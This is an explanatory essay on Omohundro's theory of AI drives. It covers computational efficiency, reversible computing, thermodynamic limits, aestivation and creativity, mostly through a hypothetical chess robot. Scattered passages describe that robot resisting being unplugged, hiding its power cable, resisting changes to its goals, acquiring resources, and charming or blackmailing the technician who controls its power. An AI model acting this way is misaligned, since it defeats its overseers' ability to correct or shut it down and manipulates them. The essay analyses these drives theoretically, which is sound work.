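At the far end of the range, the program only looks up answers in a table. Such tables soon become impractical as the inputs grow. A multiplication table for every pair of whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, and one for every pair below a million has a trillion. Most programs do better to store the results they need often and recompute the rest. The resource balance principle determines how many results to store, because the space for one more answer could be used by another part of the system.

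Omohundro predicts that self-improving systems will find optimisations that no human programmer would consider. For example, a system could keep its data compressed in main memory, which is large but slow to reach, and decompress it when it arrives in the cache, which is small and fast. Data can travel between the two only at a limited rate, so compressed data takes less time to move. Suppose a block of data normally takes 1,000 nanoseconds to move. If compression halves its size, the move takes 500 nanoseconds, and the system saves time overall only if decompression takes less than another 500.

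Whether compressing data in memory helps depends on the data, the processor and how often the program uses each block. A programmer would have to work this out separately for every program and every machine. Hardware engineers have already built memory that compresses its contents in a similar way, so the obstacle is the amount of work programmers would have to do.

Omohundro estimated in 2007, using a standard model of software costs, that a program of a million lines would take human programmers about 5,600 person-months and cost $89 million. That is roughly nine lines of working code per programmer per day. At that price, few optimisations pay for themselves. A machine that could find the same optimisations for a few cents of electricity would have reason to make many more of them, even if it were no cleverer than the programmers. AI systems have since improved some algorithms that people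 had studied for decades.

Programmers also often choose how to organise a program's data long before they know how people will use the program, and changing the choice later may mean rewriting much of the code. Omohundro wanted a "software synthesis" system to make such choices. Given an exact description of the task, the probabilities of the different inputs and a description of the hardware, it would produce provably correct code with the shortest expected running time. A system that could do this for its own code could revise its choices whenever its work changed.

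### How long to think before acting

All this planning takes time that the agent could spend acting. The chess robot has this problem on every move because it plays against a clock. Suppose the first second of thought adds 4 percentage points to its chance of winning, the next adds 2, the third 1, and the fourth 0.5. Each second also takes away 0.8 points, because it leaves less time for later moves. The robot should think for three seconds, for a net gain of 4.6 points, because a fourth would reduce the gain to 4.3.

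But deciding how long to think also takes thought. The robot could think about how long to spend on that decision too, and so on without end. Omohundro replies that the regress stops because, at some point, acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further.

In the example, a robot that always thinks for two seconds gains 4.4 points, so finding the ideal time can add at most 0.2. Each second subtracts 0.8 points, so calculating the ideal time isn't worthwhile if it takes more than a quarter of a second. Calculating whether to do that calculation can add even less.

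An agent that has reason to stop thinking still needs a way to recognise when to stop. The robot could know that only 0.2 points were at stake because the example supplied the numbers. In a real game it would have to estimate them, and doing so would take time off its clock. The practical solution is to choose a good rule in advance, such as two seconds for routine moves and ten for complicated ones. The robot works out the rule once and uses it in every game, so the investment argument applies to thinking too.

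In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian had already proposed a similar way to judge agents. No real machine can be perfectly rational, so they ask which program works best on a given machine in a given environment. An agent running that program is "bounded-optimal". It may sometimes make poor moves or stop thinking too soon, as long as no other program for the same machine would do better overall. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct such agents for a simple class of machines. Someone still has to find the best program, but this can be done before the agent has to act.

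Omohundro also draws on a 2002 theorem by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. Hutter described an algorithm that can solve any well-defined problem and, on large enough instances, takes at most about five times as long as the fastest algorithm for that problem. Hutter's algorithm spends most of its time running the best program it has found so far, and the rest searching for a proof that another program would be faster.

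The theorem works for the same reason that efficiency improvements are worthwhile. Finding the proof may take an enormous amount of time, but the algorithm has to find it only once, and on a large enough problem that time becomes small compared with the rest of the work. The problem may have to be larger than any that anyone will ever have, and Omohundro says that the result isn't directly practical. But the theorem shows that a program can divide its time between working and looking for better ways to work without wasting most of it.

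### From constant action to full rationality

Omohundro addresses how much intelligence an efficient system should have through his "rationally shaped" systems, a graded series of designs that he set out in slides in 2011 and in his 2012 chapter. He imagines a perfectly rational designer, the "shaper", who must build an agent from limited computing power and chooses the permitted design with the highest expected utility. The best design depends on the available computing power and on the world the agent will live in. *Minds Making Minds* (Omohundro, 2011) gives examples of small worlds in which the simplest designs are already perfect.

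| Design | What the agent does | Where this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Constant action | Always does the same thing | A line with food at the left end and electric shocks at the right |
| Stimulus-response | Reacts to what it senses now, without memory | A grid with food in the middle and shocks around the edge |
| Simple learning | Estimates a few unknown facts, then uses them | Two levers that pay out at unknown rates |
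| Deliberation | Builds a model of its world and reasons about it | A world that could be any one of many complicated kinds |
| Meta-reasoning | Manages its own thinking | Long lives with many competing uses of time |
| Self-improvement | Models and redesigns every part of itself | Omohundro gives no simple example |
| Full rationality | Computes the best action exactly | Any world, given enough computing power |

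On the line, an agent should always move left. It doesn't need senses or memory, and a more intelligent agent couldn't do better. On the grid, the agent only needs to know whether it is left or right of the middle, and whether it is above or below it. It can then reach the food by following a short list of rules.

The agent has to learn which of the two levers gives better rewards because the shaper doesn't know. It has to try both, and it loses some reward each time it pulls the worse one. It should experiment until it is confident enough to choose, then pull only the lever it believes is better. Mathematicians have worked out exactly when it should stop experimenting.

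Deliberation becomes worthwhile when there are too many possible worlds for the shaper to store a full set of responses to each. The shaper instead stores a compressed description of each world. Once the agent finds out which world it is in, it deletes the other descriptions and works out responses only for that world. Programmers make the same trade when they compress code, saving space but using more time.

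Omohundro also finds examples in biology. The bacterium *E. coli* has only 4,377 genes, yet it can sense where in the gut it is best off. Ants of the species *Temnothorax albipennis* can choose a new nest without any single ant having to compare all the sites. A scout that finds a good site leads another ant to it, and the colony moves in once enough ants have gathered there.

Omohundro expects each increase in computing power to add less utility than the last, because a little more computing power lets a simple agent learn a lot about the world but lets a clever one learn only subtleties. Computing power also has a cost, so the shaper should make an agent more intelligent until the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. If the shaper has separate designs to choose from, it should keep moving to the next more intelligent one as long as that step adds more utility than it costs.

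Some invented numbers show how this can favour different designs in different places. All of them are in units of utility.

| Design | Cost | Simple niche: benefit | Simple niche: net | Complex niche: benefit | Complex niche: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-response | 1 | 90 | 89 | 10 | 9 |
| Simple learning | 10 | 95 | 85 | 40 | 30 |
| Deliberation | 40 | 96 | 56 | 90 | 50 |

The deliberating agent performs best in both niches, but in the simple one it uses far more resources than its extra performance is worth. Omohundro uses this reasoning to explain why insects persist alongside mammals. A small brain may be the best use of resources in a niche where a large one would add little benefit.

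An efficient system may be a simple one. If the chess robot had only one opponent, who always played the same moves, it could store a winning reply to each move and delete its search routine. It would then be less intelligent but more efficient, provided it was sure nothing would change. The robot Omohundro describes has far more use for intelligence, because it faces many good players and people who might unplug it. Cheaper computing power would also justify more intelligence. The drive for efficiency favours adding intelligence as long as the benefit to the task outweighs the resources used.

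Performance may also rise less smoothly with added resources than the curve suggests. Small additions of memory may not help an agent until it has enough to learn, at which point its performance jumps. A shaper that stopped at the first unprofitable increase could therefore miss a very profitable one just after it.

### Why efficiency requires self-understanding

The shaper can be part of the system it shapes, in which case the system improves itself. To do this well, the system has to know how it works, so Omohundro's 2012 chapter lists self-understanding alongside self-improvement under efficiency. The talk slides in *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2014) list both under efficiency and also give self-improvement its own heading.

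Mistakes in self-modification last as long as improvements do, and a change that damages the system's goals is especially harmful. Omohundro therefore expects systems to study themselves in detail before they change anything about themselves.

The faster search routine shows why this caution can be efficient. Suppose the change uses 1,000 units and saves 2 per run, but has a 1% chance of damaging the robot's goals, at a loss of 100,000 units. The expected loss is another 1,000 units, so the robot needs 1,000 runs to break even. If it first uses 300 units to study its own code, and this reduces the risk to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 100. The total is then 1,400 units, and the robot breaks even after 700 runs.

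Omohundro writes that a fully self-improving system needs formal models of its own program, its programming language, the logic it uses for reasoning and its hardware. It also has to write and run new code, learn from watching that code run, and reason about possible changes to any part of itself. In 2007 he knew of at least five groups trying to build such systems, but none had succeeded.

Omohundro conjectured in 2011 that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best rational mind for their computing resources. The 2014 slides list this convergence as a feature of the self-improvement drive, without the label "conjecture". It still may not happen, because a system that improves itself through small changes can get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse, even when a complete redesign would make it better. The system could look for such a redesign, but it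 would have to spend resources on the search without knowing whether a better design existed.

According to Omohundro, every limited AI will want to improve itself, but a fully rational system has no need to. Such a system can't improve the quality of its decisions, because it already makes the best ones possible. But if computation takes any time or energy, it still has reason to improve itself so that it reaches the same decisions with less of either.

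## Efficient use of matter and energy

Omohundro applies the efficiency drive to physical objects as well as programs. In the abstract of his 2007 paper, he predicts that self-improving systems will build structures with atomic precision, act slowly enough to lose very little energy, compute without erasing information, and replace physical things with virtual ones.

Each prediction assumes that the laws of physics permit the saving and that an agent would gain enough from it to justify the time and equipment it takes. The physics is mostly well established. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what the agent wants and what it is short of. For example, an agent short of time may have good reason to waste energy.

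### Building atom by atom

Building or dismantling an object made of ordinary solid material always wastes some energy, because nobody knows exactly where its atoms are or which bonds will break next. Omohundro told a Stanford audience in October 2007 that a machine with this information could form each bond slowly and store the energy released, much as an electric car recovers energy when it brakes. In principle, he said, construction could then release arbitrarily little heat.

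The potential energy saving is large. Breaking every bond in a kilogram of diamond takes about 60 megajoules, roughly the energy in two litres of petrol. Atomic precision would also save matter, because a part without flaws can be thinner and still carry the same load.

Omohundro's example was a manufacturing system designed by the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed making products by positioning individual atoms and molecules. The machine would weigh about a kilogram, run on acetone and air, and make a kilogram of product an hour for about a dollar. Omohundro said it could make anything from laptops to diamond rings, as well as copies of itself.

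Drexler, who was in the audience, objected that Omohundro was crediting the device with too much. He said it could do "a limited class of things, and certainly not reversibly", although he agreed that it could build a very broad class of working systems. Omohundro's figures support the point about reversibility. The machine needs about 1.3 kilowatts to make one kilogram of product per hour, or 4.7 megajoules per kilogram. Omohundro's "no lower limit" therefore describes an ideal process, and even his advanced example falls well short of it.

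### Replacing things with simulations

An agent can often save more by representing an object in a computer instead of building it. Lifting a 50-gram chess piece five centimetres takes about 0.025 joules. Recording the same move in a computer's memory takes less than a millionth of that energy and requires no board, table or arm.

The chess robot gains from simulation only if its utility function counts simulated games. If it values games on a real board, simulated ones give it counterfeit utility. Likewise, an agent that wants to feed people can't do so with simulated food, though it might test many irrigation schemes in simulation before building one.

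A simulation also has to leave out most of the detail. Ten bits can record a chess piece's type, colour and square, but recording the position of every atom in the wood would take more matter than the piece contains, at least with any known form of memory. Virtualisation therefore saves resources when the agent's goal depends on only a few features of the thing replaced. The more of its activity an agent moves into computers, the more it gains from reducing the energy that computation uses.

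### Landauer's principle and Bennett's method

In the 1960s, many researchers thought that every step of a computation had to use some minimum amount of energy. It later became clear that the minimum applies only to erasing information. According to Landauer's principle, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, this comes to

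$$kT\ln 2=(1.38\times10^{-23})\times300\times0.693\approx2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

The heat follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so two possible states of the memory have become one. Total entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in, can't fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, which they do by absorbing heat.

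A computer that never erased anything would avoid this minimum, but ordinary arithmetic constantly erases information. Works in Progress gives the example of adding 3 and 5. Once the machine keeps only the 8, the original numbers can't be recovered. Keeping the 3 as well would make the step reversible, because the machine could recover the 5 by subtraction.

Keeping everything would soon fill the memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to clear it without erasing:

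1. The machine computes forwards from its input and keeps a record of every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into a blank register.
3. It runs the whole computation backwards, which undoes the record step by step until the workspace is blank again.

At the end, the machine holds only the input and the answer. Omohundro describes the copying as the step that produces entropy. More exactly, the entropy comes from preparing the blank register, because the machine must erase an old answer to make room for a new one.

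Suppose a calculation produces a million intermediate bits and a 64-bit answer. A machine that erases all the intermediate bits at 300 kelvin must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of heat. With Bennett's method, it only has to erase the 64-bit answer, which lowers the minimum to 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 16,000 times less.

In exchange, the machine takes twice as many steps and needs room for the whole record. It can shrink the record by taking more steps. For example, if a calculation has four stages of 1,000 steps each, the basic method takes 8,000 steps and stores a record of 4,000. The machine could instead save the result of each stage and immediately run that stage backwards, so that it never stores a record of more than 1,000 steps. It must then clear the three intermediate results, and clearing each one reversibly requires running a stage forwards and backwards again, which raises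 the total to 14,000 steps.

A real machine cannot avoid erasure altogether, because its parts produce errors. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that error correction is irreversible. A computer can delay the erasure by moving a faulty bit into a spare memory cell, but it has to erase that cell before reusing it.

### A gigaflop on 60 nanowatts

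Omohundro also told the Stanford audience about a computer that Drexler had designed from purely mechanical parts. It would fit into a cube about 400 nanometres on a side and run at one gigaflop, or a billion arithmetic operations a second, on 60 nanowatts. Each operation would use

$$\frac{60\times10^{-9}\ \text{watts}}{10^{9}\ \text{operations per second}}=6\times10^{-17}\ \text{joules}$$

Each arithmetic operation in the design uses about 20,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at 300 kelvin. This comparison somewhat overstates the design's inefficiency, because an arithmetic operation involves many bits. Adding two 64-bit numbers and keeping only the 64-bit result can erase 64 bits, and the design uses about 330 times the minimum energy for that.

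Heat would still limit how small such a computer could be. A kilowatt would run more than ten billion of these processors, with a total volume of about a cubic millimetre. Omohundro allowed for a computer the size of a sugar cube, since a cubic millimetre could hardly get rid of a kilowatt of heat. An agent with this hardware would have a reason to use less energy per operation, because it could then pack the processors more tightly.

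### How slowly should an agent act?

Slow action saves energy for a different reason from reversible logic. An ordinary chip represents a 1 by suddenly connecting a wire to its power supply, and the rush of current through the wire's resistance produces heat. An adiabatic chip raises the voltage gradually. If the wire has resistance *R* and capacitance *C*, and the voltage rises to *V* over a time *t* much longer than *RC*, the energy lost is about

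$$E_{\text{lost}}\approx\frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2$$

An adiabatic circuit that takes ten times as long loses a tenth as much energy. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing such circuits, describes this tradeoff between speed and energy as roughly one for one. It also says that adiabatic chips need reversible logic because recovering the energy requires steering the charge back out of the wire, which the circuit can do only if it also undoes the computation that put the charge there.

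An agent can make up for slow chips by using more of them. Ten chips running at a tenth of the speed do the same work per hour as one fast chip and lose a tenth as much energy in total, but the agent has to build and house all ten.

Even with unlimited time, slower is not always better. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, note that friction per operation falls as the operation takes longer, while errors may keep occurring at a constant rate. Past some point, the agent loses more by correcting the extra errors than it saves in friction. Tying up hardware and delaying results also get worse with time, so a simple version of the total cost per operation is

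$$\text{cost}(t)=\frac{a}{t}+(b+h)\,t$$

Here *a* measures friction, *b* the cost of errors, and *h* the value of the hardware and opportunities that the agent gives up by taking longer. The cost is lowest when *t* = √(*a*/(*b*+*h*)). With *a* = 100 and *b* = 1, the best speed varies with *h* as follows.

| Value of lost time, *h* | Best time per operation | Energy lost to friction |
|---|---|---|
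| 0 (time is free) | 10 | 10 |
| 3 (hardware is scarce) | 5 | 20 |
| 99 (a rival is close behind) | 1 | 100 |

The agent in a race loses ten times as much energy as the one with time to spare, though each is efficient by its own standards. Omohundro's acquisition drives favour speed, so they push an agent towards the bottom row. His theory therefore seems to predict that an agent will act fast and waste energy while it is expanding, then slow down and conserve energy once it has little left to acquire.

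The most efficient design also depends on which resource is scarce. *Slysh haloes*, a 2026 paper on how astronomers might detect the waste heat of alien computers, concludes that a small, hot computer gets the most computing speed from each kilogram, while a cold one gets the most computation from each joule. An agent short of matter would have reason to build the hot one, although it uses more energy.

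### Where chips stand in 2025 and 2026

Today's chips use more than a thousand times the theoretical minimum energy to erase a bit, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025). Their signals must be strong enough that random thermal motion won't corrupt them, and the chips normally turn all of the signal's energy into heat.

Weaker signals can close only part of this gap. The chance that heat will flip a bit is roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy barrier that keeps the bit in place. At the Landauer limit, *kT* ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit is useless. Suppose a chip has ten billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second, and its designers accept one error about every 12 days. The chance of error per switch must then be about one in 10²⁵, which requires a barrier of 58 *kT*, or 83 times the Landauer limit. On this rough estimate, a chip that throws away its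 signal energy can improve its energy efficiency about 12-fold rather than a thousandfold.

This helps explain why Frank (2021), in *Reversible Computing*, argued that conventional computing was approaching hard thermodynamic limits, even though chips were still far from Landauer's limit. Michael Frank has worked on the problem since the 1990s. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that he started out interested in AI and turned to the physics of computing when he realised how much energy AI would use.

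Frank now works at Vaire Computing, a London company that has built a reversible test chip called Ice River. Clarke reported in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the company's simulations, run before the chip arrived, predicted it would recycle half its energy. In May 2025, Kahn reported that early component tests pointed to a similar saving, though nobody had yet independently verified it.

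When Vaire tested the chip that August, it drew around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank said it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that swings back and forth like a pendulum. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives more detailed figures from Vaire, with an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If the factor is the energy a circuit would otherwise have drawn divided by the energy it did draw, the savings are 44% and 29%. The chip thus came closer to the prediction when only moving charge around than when doing arithmetic.

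A 30% saving is useful, but it would only bring a chip from a thousand times the Landauer limit to about 700 times. Vaire had also kept the logic simple, and Clarke reports that it left competitive speed and size to a second chip. Outside engineers told Science News that Vaire was closer to a practical reversible chip than anyone before it, but that the technology was slow and would take a long time to become mainstream. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still describes Vaire's product as a promising component that needs further demonstrations.

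The overhead of reversible logic is also a practical problem. *RENESIS* lists extra wires, unwanted outputs and the work of undoing each computation, all of which reduce the net energy saved. The tool estimates the net savings separately for each circuit. *RENESIS* recommends adiabatic chips for highly repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, so an agent with varied, occasional tasks would have less reason to want one.

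Superconductors may allow larger savings. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) calculates that one superconducting circuit would recycle 29/30 of its energy from each clock cycle to the next. Physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have used the position of a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor to store a bit at 4.2 kelvin. They put its energy use at about five times the Landauer limit for that temperature. But they measured the losses while rocking the whirlpool back and forth, and used a simulation to estimate the energy needed for an actual erasure. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, one of the paper's three reviewers opposed publication of the final version, arguing that the team had inferred the work done instead of observing it.

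The estimate also leaves out refrigeration. At 4.2 kelvin the Landauer limit is 71 times lower than at 300 kelvin, so five times the limit is only 2 × 10⁻²² joules. However, even a perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin would need about 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat. That brings the total to 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is five times the room-temperature limit, so the cold gives no advantage. Real refrigerators need much more work than a perfect one.

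### Waiting for a colder universe

The refrigerator would be unnecessary if the surroundings were already cold. Sandberg and colleagues use this point to explain why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. Space is at about 3 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe, and it cools as the universe expands. A civilisation that wants as much computation as possible might therefore gather resources, shut down and wait for space to cool. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the term for sleeping through a hot season.

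The universe's background temperature should level off at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, some 1.4 trillion years from now. At that temperature, a joule would allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today, and the Earth's mass converted to energy would support more computation than the observable universe could now. Sandberg and colleagues accept that the practical gain would be smaller. In about 270 billion years, at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects would replace heat as the main cause of errors, and a civilisation might sensibly start computing then. A joule would then allow about 300 million times as many erasures as it does now.

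An agent that waits that long risks losing everything to an accident or a rival. If the risk is the same each year, even a gain of 10³⁰ justifies waiting 1.4 trillion years only if the annual risk is below about one in 20 billion. For the shorter wait, the threshold is about one in 14 billion. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mature civilisation would have removed most dangers, and that its members could pause their minds so that the wait seemed instantaneous. Pausing would deal with impatience, but it wouldn't make a rival less likely to arrive.

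Bennett and colleagues dispute the physics. They argue that the scarce resource is negentropy rather than energy. Negentropy is the amount by which a system falls short of its maximum entropy, and so how much disorder it can still absorb. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information, whatever the temperature of the background radiation. In their view, Sandberg and colleagues tacitly assume that the entropy from erased bits has to go into that radiation, which would make waiting worthwhile, but the present universe has many other places to put the entropy.

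An agent might have two equal blocks of matter, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, each of which needs one joule to warm by one degree. An ideal engine running on the temperature difference can move entropy from a computer's memory into the colder block until both blocks reach 250 kelvin, erasing about 4.7 × 10²² bits. The engine exchanges no heat with the background radiation, so the agent can erase the same number of bits now as it could in a trillion years.

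Waiting starts to pay once everything the agent controls has reached a single temperature and only the contrast with the sky remains. Suppose the agent has a store of matter with heat capacity *C*, and the store's temperature in kelvin is *x* times that of the sky. Bennett and colleagues calculate that the number of bits it can erase is at most

$$N=\frac{C\,(x-1-\ln x)}{k\ln 2}$$

If the store is at 300 kelvin and the sky is at 3 kelvin, the bracket equals about 94. If the agent waits until the sky has cooled to 0.3 kelvin, the bracket equals about 992, so waiting multiplies the number of erasures by more than ten. An agent that uses the temperature difference immediately cools its store to 3 kelvin, and it gains almost nothing more if it then uses each small drop in the sky's temperature as it comes.

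Bennett and colleagues argue that even then, the agent could put off the wait by trapping some of the background radiation in an insulated box. As the universe cooled, the agent could make new boxes and exploit the temperature difference between old and new ones. It would have to wait only after it had taken control of all the matter within reach and used it up. They add that a more realistic model of the universe might remove the reason to wait even at that stage.

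Bennett and colleagues' reply is convincing on the thermodynamics, since they show exactly which assumption makes waiting worthwhile and why it fails today. The reply is also awkward for Omohundro, who expected efficiency to have mainly good effects. On their account, the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an additional reason to take over as much of it as possible, including cold, inert matter that would otherwise be useless. At this scale, even an agent that only wanted to reduce waste would have a reason to acquire more resources.

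## The creativity drive: finding new subgoals and strategies

An agent that wants to save energy may have to find methods it doesn't yet have, and Omohundro's creativity drive is the tendency to look for them. For example, clearing a computer's memory without erasing it saves energy, but Bennett first had to work out how to do it.

Omohundro defined the creativity drive in 2007 as a search for new subgoals, and in 2012 as a search for new ways to turn resources into utility. Neither definition is longer than a sentence, so the evidence for what he meant comes mainly from the abstract of his 2007 paper and his talks that autumn.

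Omohundro predicts in his abstract that the drive will lead to new concepts, algorithms, theorems, devices and processes. For the chess robot, a new concept might be a way of classifying positions that shows which are worth studying, and a new algorithm might skip hopeless lines of play. A theorem might prove that a certain endgame is always a draw, so the robot never has to search it again. The robot might also design a chip for searching positions, and then a cheaper process for making the chip. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly predicts that scientific discovery will be instrumental to AI, since an agent that knows more about its environment can better maximise its utility.

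The two definitions don't cover quite the same inventions. Suppose the robot finds a new way to hide its power cable. Hiding the cable is a new subgoal, so it is creative by the 2007 definition. But it protects resources instead of using them to play chess, so it fits better under self-protection in the 2012 scheme. Similarly, a new method of stealing money is creative by the 2007 definition but belongs under acquisition in the 2012 scheme.

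### When a search is worthwhile

Looking for a new method takes time that an agent could spend using an old one. Suppose the chess robot's present method yields 10 units of utility a day. If it stops for ten days to search, it has a 30% chance of finding a method that yields 15 units a day, and otherwise it finds nothing. After the search it expects 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10, or 11.5 units a day. Over *T* days in total, the two choices give

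$$\text{with search: }11.5\,(T-10)\qquad\text{without search: }10\,T$$

Over 20 days, searching yields an expected 115 units, compared with 200 without searching. Over 100 days, it yields an expected 1,035, compared with 1,000. The two options break even at about 77 days, so a robot with 100 days ahead of it should search, even though the search will probably fail.

If the search fails, the robot loses only ten days of work, because it can go back to its old method. This can make a wild idea more worth trying than a modest one. Over 100 days, the robot would make 1,000 units without searching. A ten-day search with a 50% chance of finding a method that makes 12 units a day would lower that to 990 on average. A ten-day search with a 10% chance of finding a method that makes 30 units a day would raise it to 1,080.

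The calculation changes if an experiment can do lasting damage. In the original example, the search gains only 35 units over 100 days, so a 3.4% chance that it destroys the robot would cancel the gain. A cautious agent would be much more willing to test a new chess opening than a new kind of reactor in the building that houses it.

The number of machines also matters, because once one machine finds a better method, all of them can use it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes knowledge as non-rivalrous, meaning that one agent's use of it leaves no less for others. Suppose the robot controls ten identical machines and assigns one to the search. Over 20 days, the group's expected output is 2,050 units with the search and 2,000 without it, whereas a single machine would have lost 85 units by searching. The break-even point falls from 77 days to about 17. Other things being equal, large agents should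 therefore spend more on research than small ones.

Omohundro expects a stronger push towards innovation when an agent's goals are open-ended. If the robot needed only 500 units in 100 days, its old method would reach the target on day 50 and it would have no reason to search for a better one. If it needed 1,200, the old method would fall short, and searching would be its only chance of success, because a successful search would yield 1,350. An agent with a limited goal may therefore become creative only when its usual methods aren't good enough.

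The 30% chance is the weak point in all these calculations. An agent can measure how often it uses a search routine, but it has much less evidence for estimating its chance of finding something nobody has thought of. If the true chance were 20%, the 100-day search would give 990 units, and the robot would have done better to keep working.

### New means and new ends

The creativity drive leads an agent to find new ways to achieve its primary goals without changing those goals. If the chess robot takes up statistics to improve its chess, it will drop the subject when something else improves its chess more. If statistics had become a primary goal, the robot would keep studying it even if its chess suffered. Omohundro's self-protective drives give the robot a reason to prevent that change, so it should strongly resist changes to its goal of winning at chess even as it invents new ways to win.

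*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) argues that an AI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals, rather than conclude that they are pointless and choose better ones, as people sometimes expect. A machine built to compute the digits of π might invent new mathematics and new kinds of computer without taking an interest in art or human happiness.

However, designers can make discovery a primary goal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2010) describes learning agents that receive a reward whenever they get better at predicting what they observe. He calls this improvement compression progress, because predictable data takes less space to store. In his example, an agent encounters red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box produces random noise. The agent learns to open the next unopened red box.

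Suppose a pattern takes 100 bits to store before the agent understands it and 30 bits afterwards. The agent gets a reward of 70, the number of bits saved. Opening the same box again brings no reward, because the pattern still takes 30 bits. The noise always takes 100 bits, so the agent gets no reward for it either.

The chess robot would ignore both kinds of box unless the patterns helped its chess. It would also keep using a good method until it found a better one, whereas Schmidhuber's agent would move on once it had nothing left to learn. *Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) allows for minds like the chess robot's, which may be satisfied with boring activities that serve their goals.

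Agents that value knowledge for its own sake might be safer in some ways. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that they would avoid stagnation and be averse to irreversible changes. Such an agent has a reason to preserve a rainforest it hasn't studied yet, while the chess robot might clear the forest to make room for computers. But these benefits come from making knowledge a primary goal, not from the creativity drive.

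A designer might still build in curiosity for instrumental reasons. An agent that lacks the information or computing power to estimate the value of each search might do better if it simply liked novelty. Human curiosity may have started this way. Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest that evolution could explain why people seek fun, since fun motivates exploration and people have depended on what they discovered.

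### Open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer, who may not know what motivates the system. A system is open-ended for an observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The sequence is novel if, for an observer who has seen only the first *t* products, there is always a later product with a larger expected prediction error. It is learnable if the expected error in predicting any given product falls as the observer sees more of the products that came before it.

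Some invented errors show the two conditions together:

| Products seen so far | Error on the 4th | Error on the 5th | Error on the 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The errors increase across each row, so later products are harder to predict from the same experience. They decrease down each column, so more experience makes the predictions more accurate.

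A television that shows random noise isn't open-ended, because the observer eventually learns the statistics of the noise and then sees nothing new. Switching between unrelated channels keeps the picture novel, but it isn't open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. In another example from Hughes and colleagues, a system designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering can, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject finds nothing new in them.

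Hughes and colleagues count the Go-playing program AlphaGo as open-ended because, as it trained, it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. Its goal was always to win at Go, so a system with a fixed, narrow goal can keep finding new strategies. This only partly supports Omohundro's case, because AlphaGo's designers built the training process that searched for those strategies. The example doesn't show that an agent would choose to search for them.

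The chess robot could also be creative without being open-ended. If it found the 15-unit method and then used it forever, the search would have been worthwhile, but an observer would soon have nothing new to learn. Real systems can run out of novelty too. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion possible variants, whose progress began to level off after about a month. Its tasks weren't rich enough and its neural network wasn't large enough to keep producing novelty.

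Sometimes a search works better if the final goal is ignored for a while. A system called POET trains a population of agents, each in its own simulated environment, while gradually changing the environments and occasionally moving agents between them. According to Hughes and colleagues, some agents eventually solve environments that are too hard to solve by direct training, because they can build on skills learned elsewhere. An agent that understood this would have an instrumental reason to explore without checking how much each step helped, and its behaviour might look just like curiosity.

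### Music, love and poetry

Omohundro told his Summit audience that creativity pushes machines in a "much more human direction" than the other drives. He feared that an AI with only those drives would act like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He said music, love and poetry can arise from exploring new ways to increase utility, even though they don't seem economically productive.

The chess robot would take up music only if it expected an hour of music to lead to more wins than an hour of anything else. For example, it might sell songs to buy processors, or write poems to charm the technician who controls its power supply. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* similarly notes that an AI loved by millions of people could influence them more easily and so increase its utility. But the robot can benefit from being loved without loving anyone, and it would stop writing poems if blackmail worked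 better on the technician.

Human art may have begun as a means to something else as well. In his November 2007 talk, Omohundro discussed Tor Nørretranders's book *The Generous Man*, which proposes that people evolved to find generosity attractive. On this theory, making beautiful art for society is a sexual signal, as is saving people from burning buildings. Omohundro concluded that AIs won't be naturally altruistic unless designers make them so. The same should apply to making art, since a machine that doesn't compete for mates doesn't need the signal. It might have to win the trust of other machines, but a proof about its own program would probably do that better than art would.

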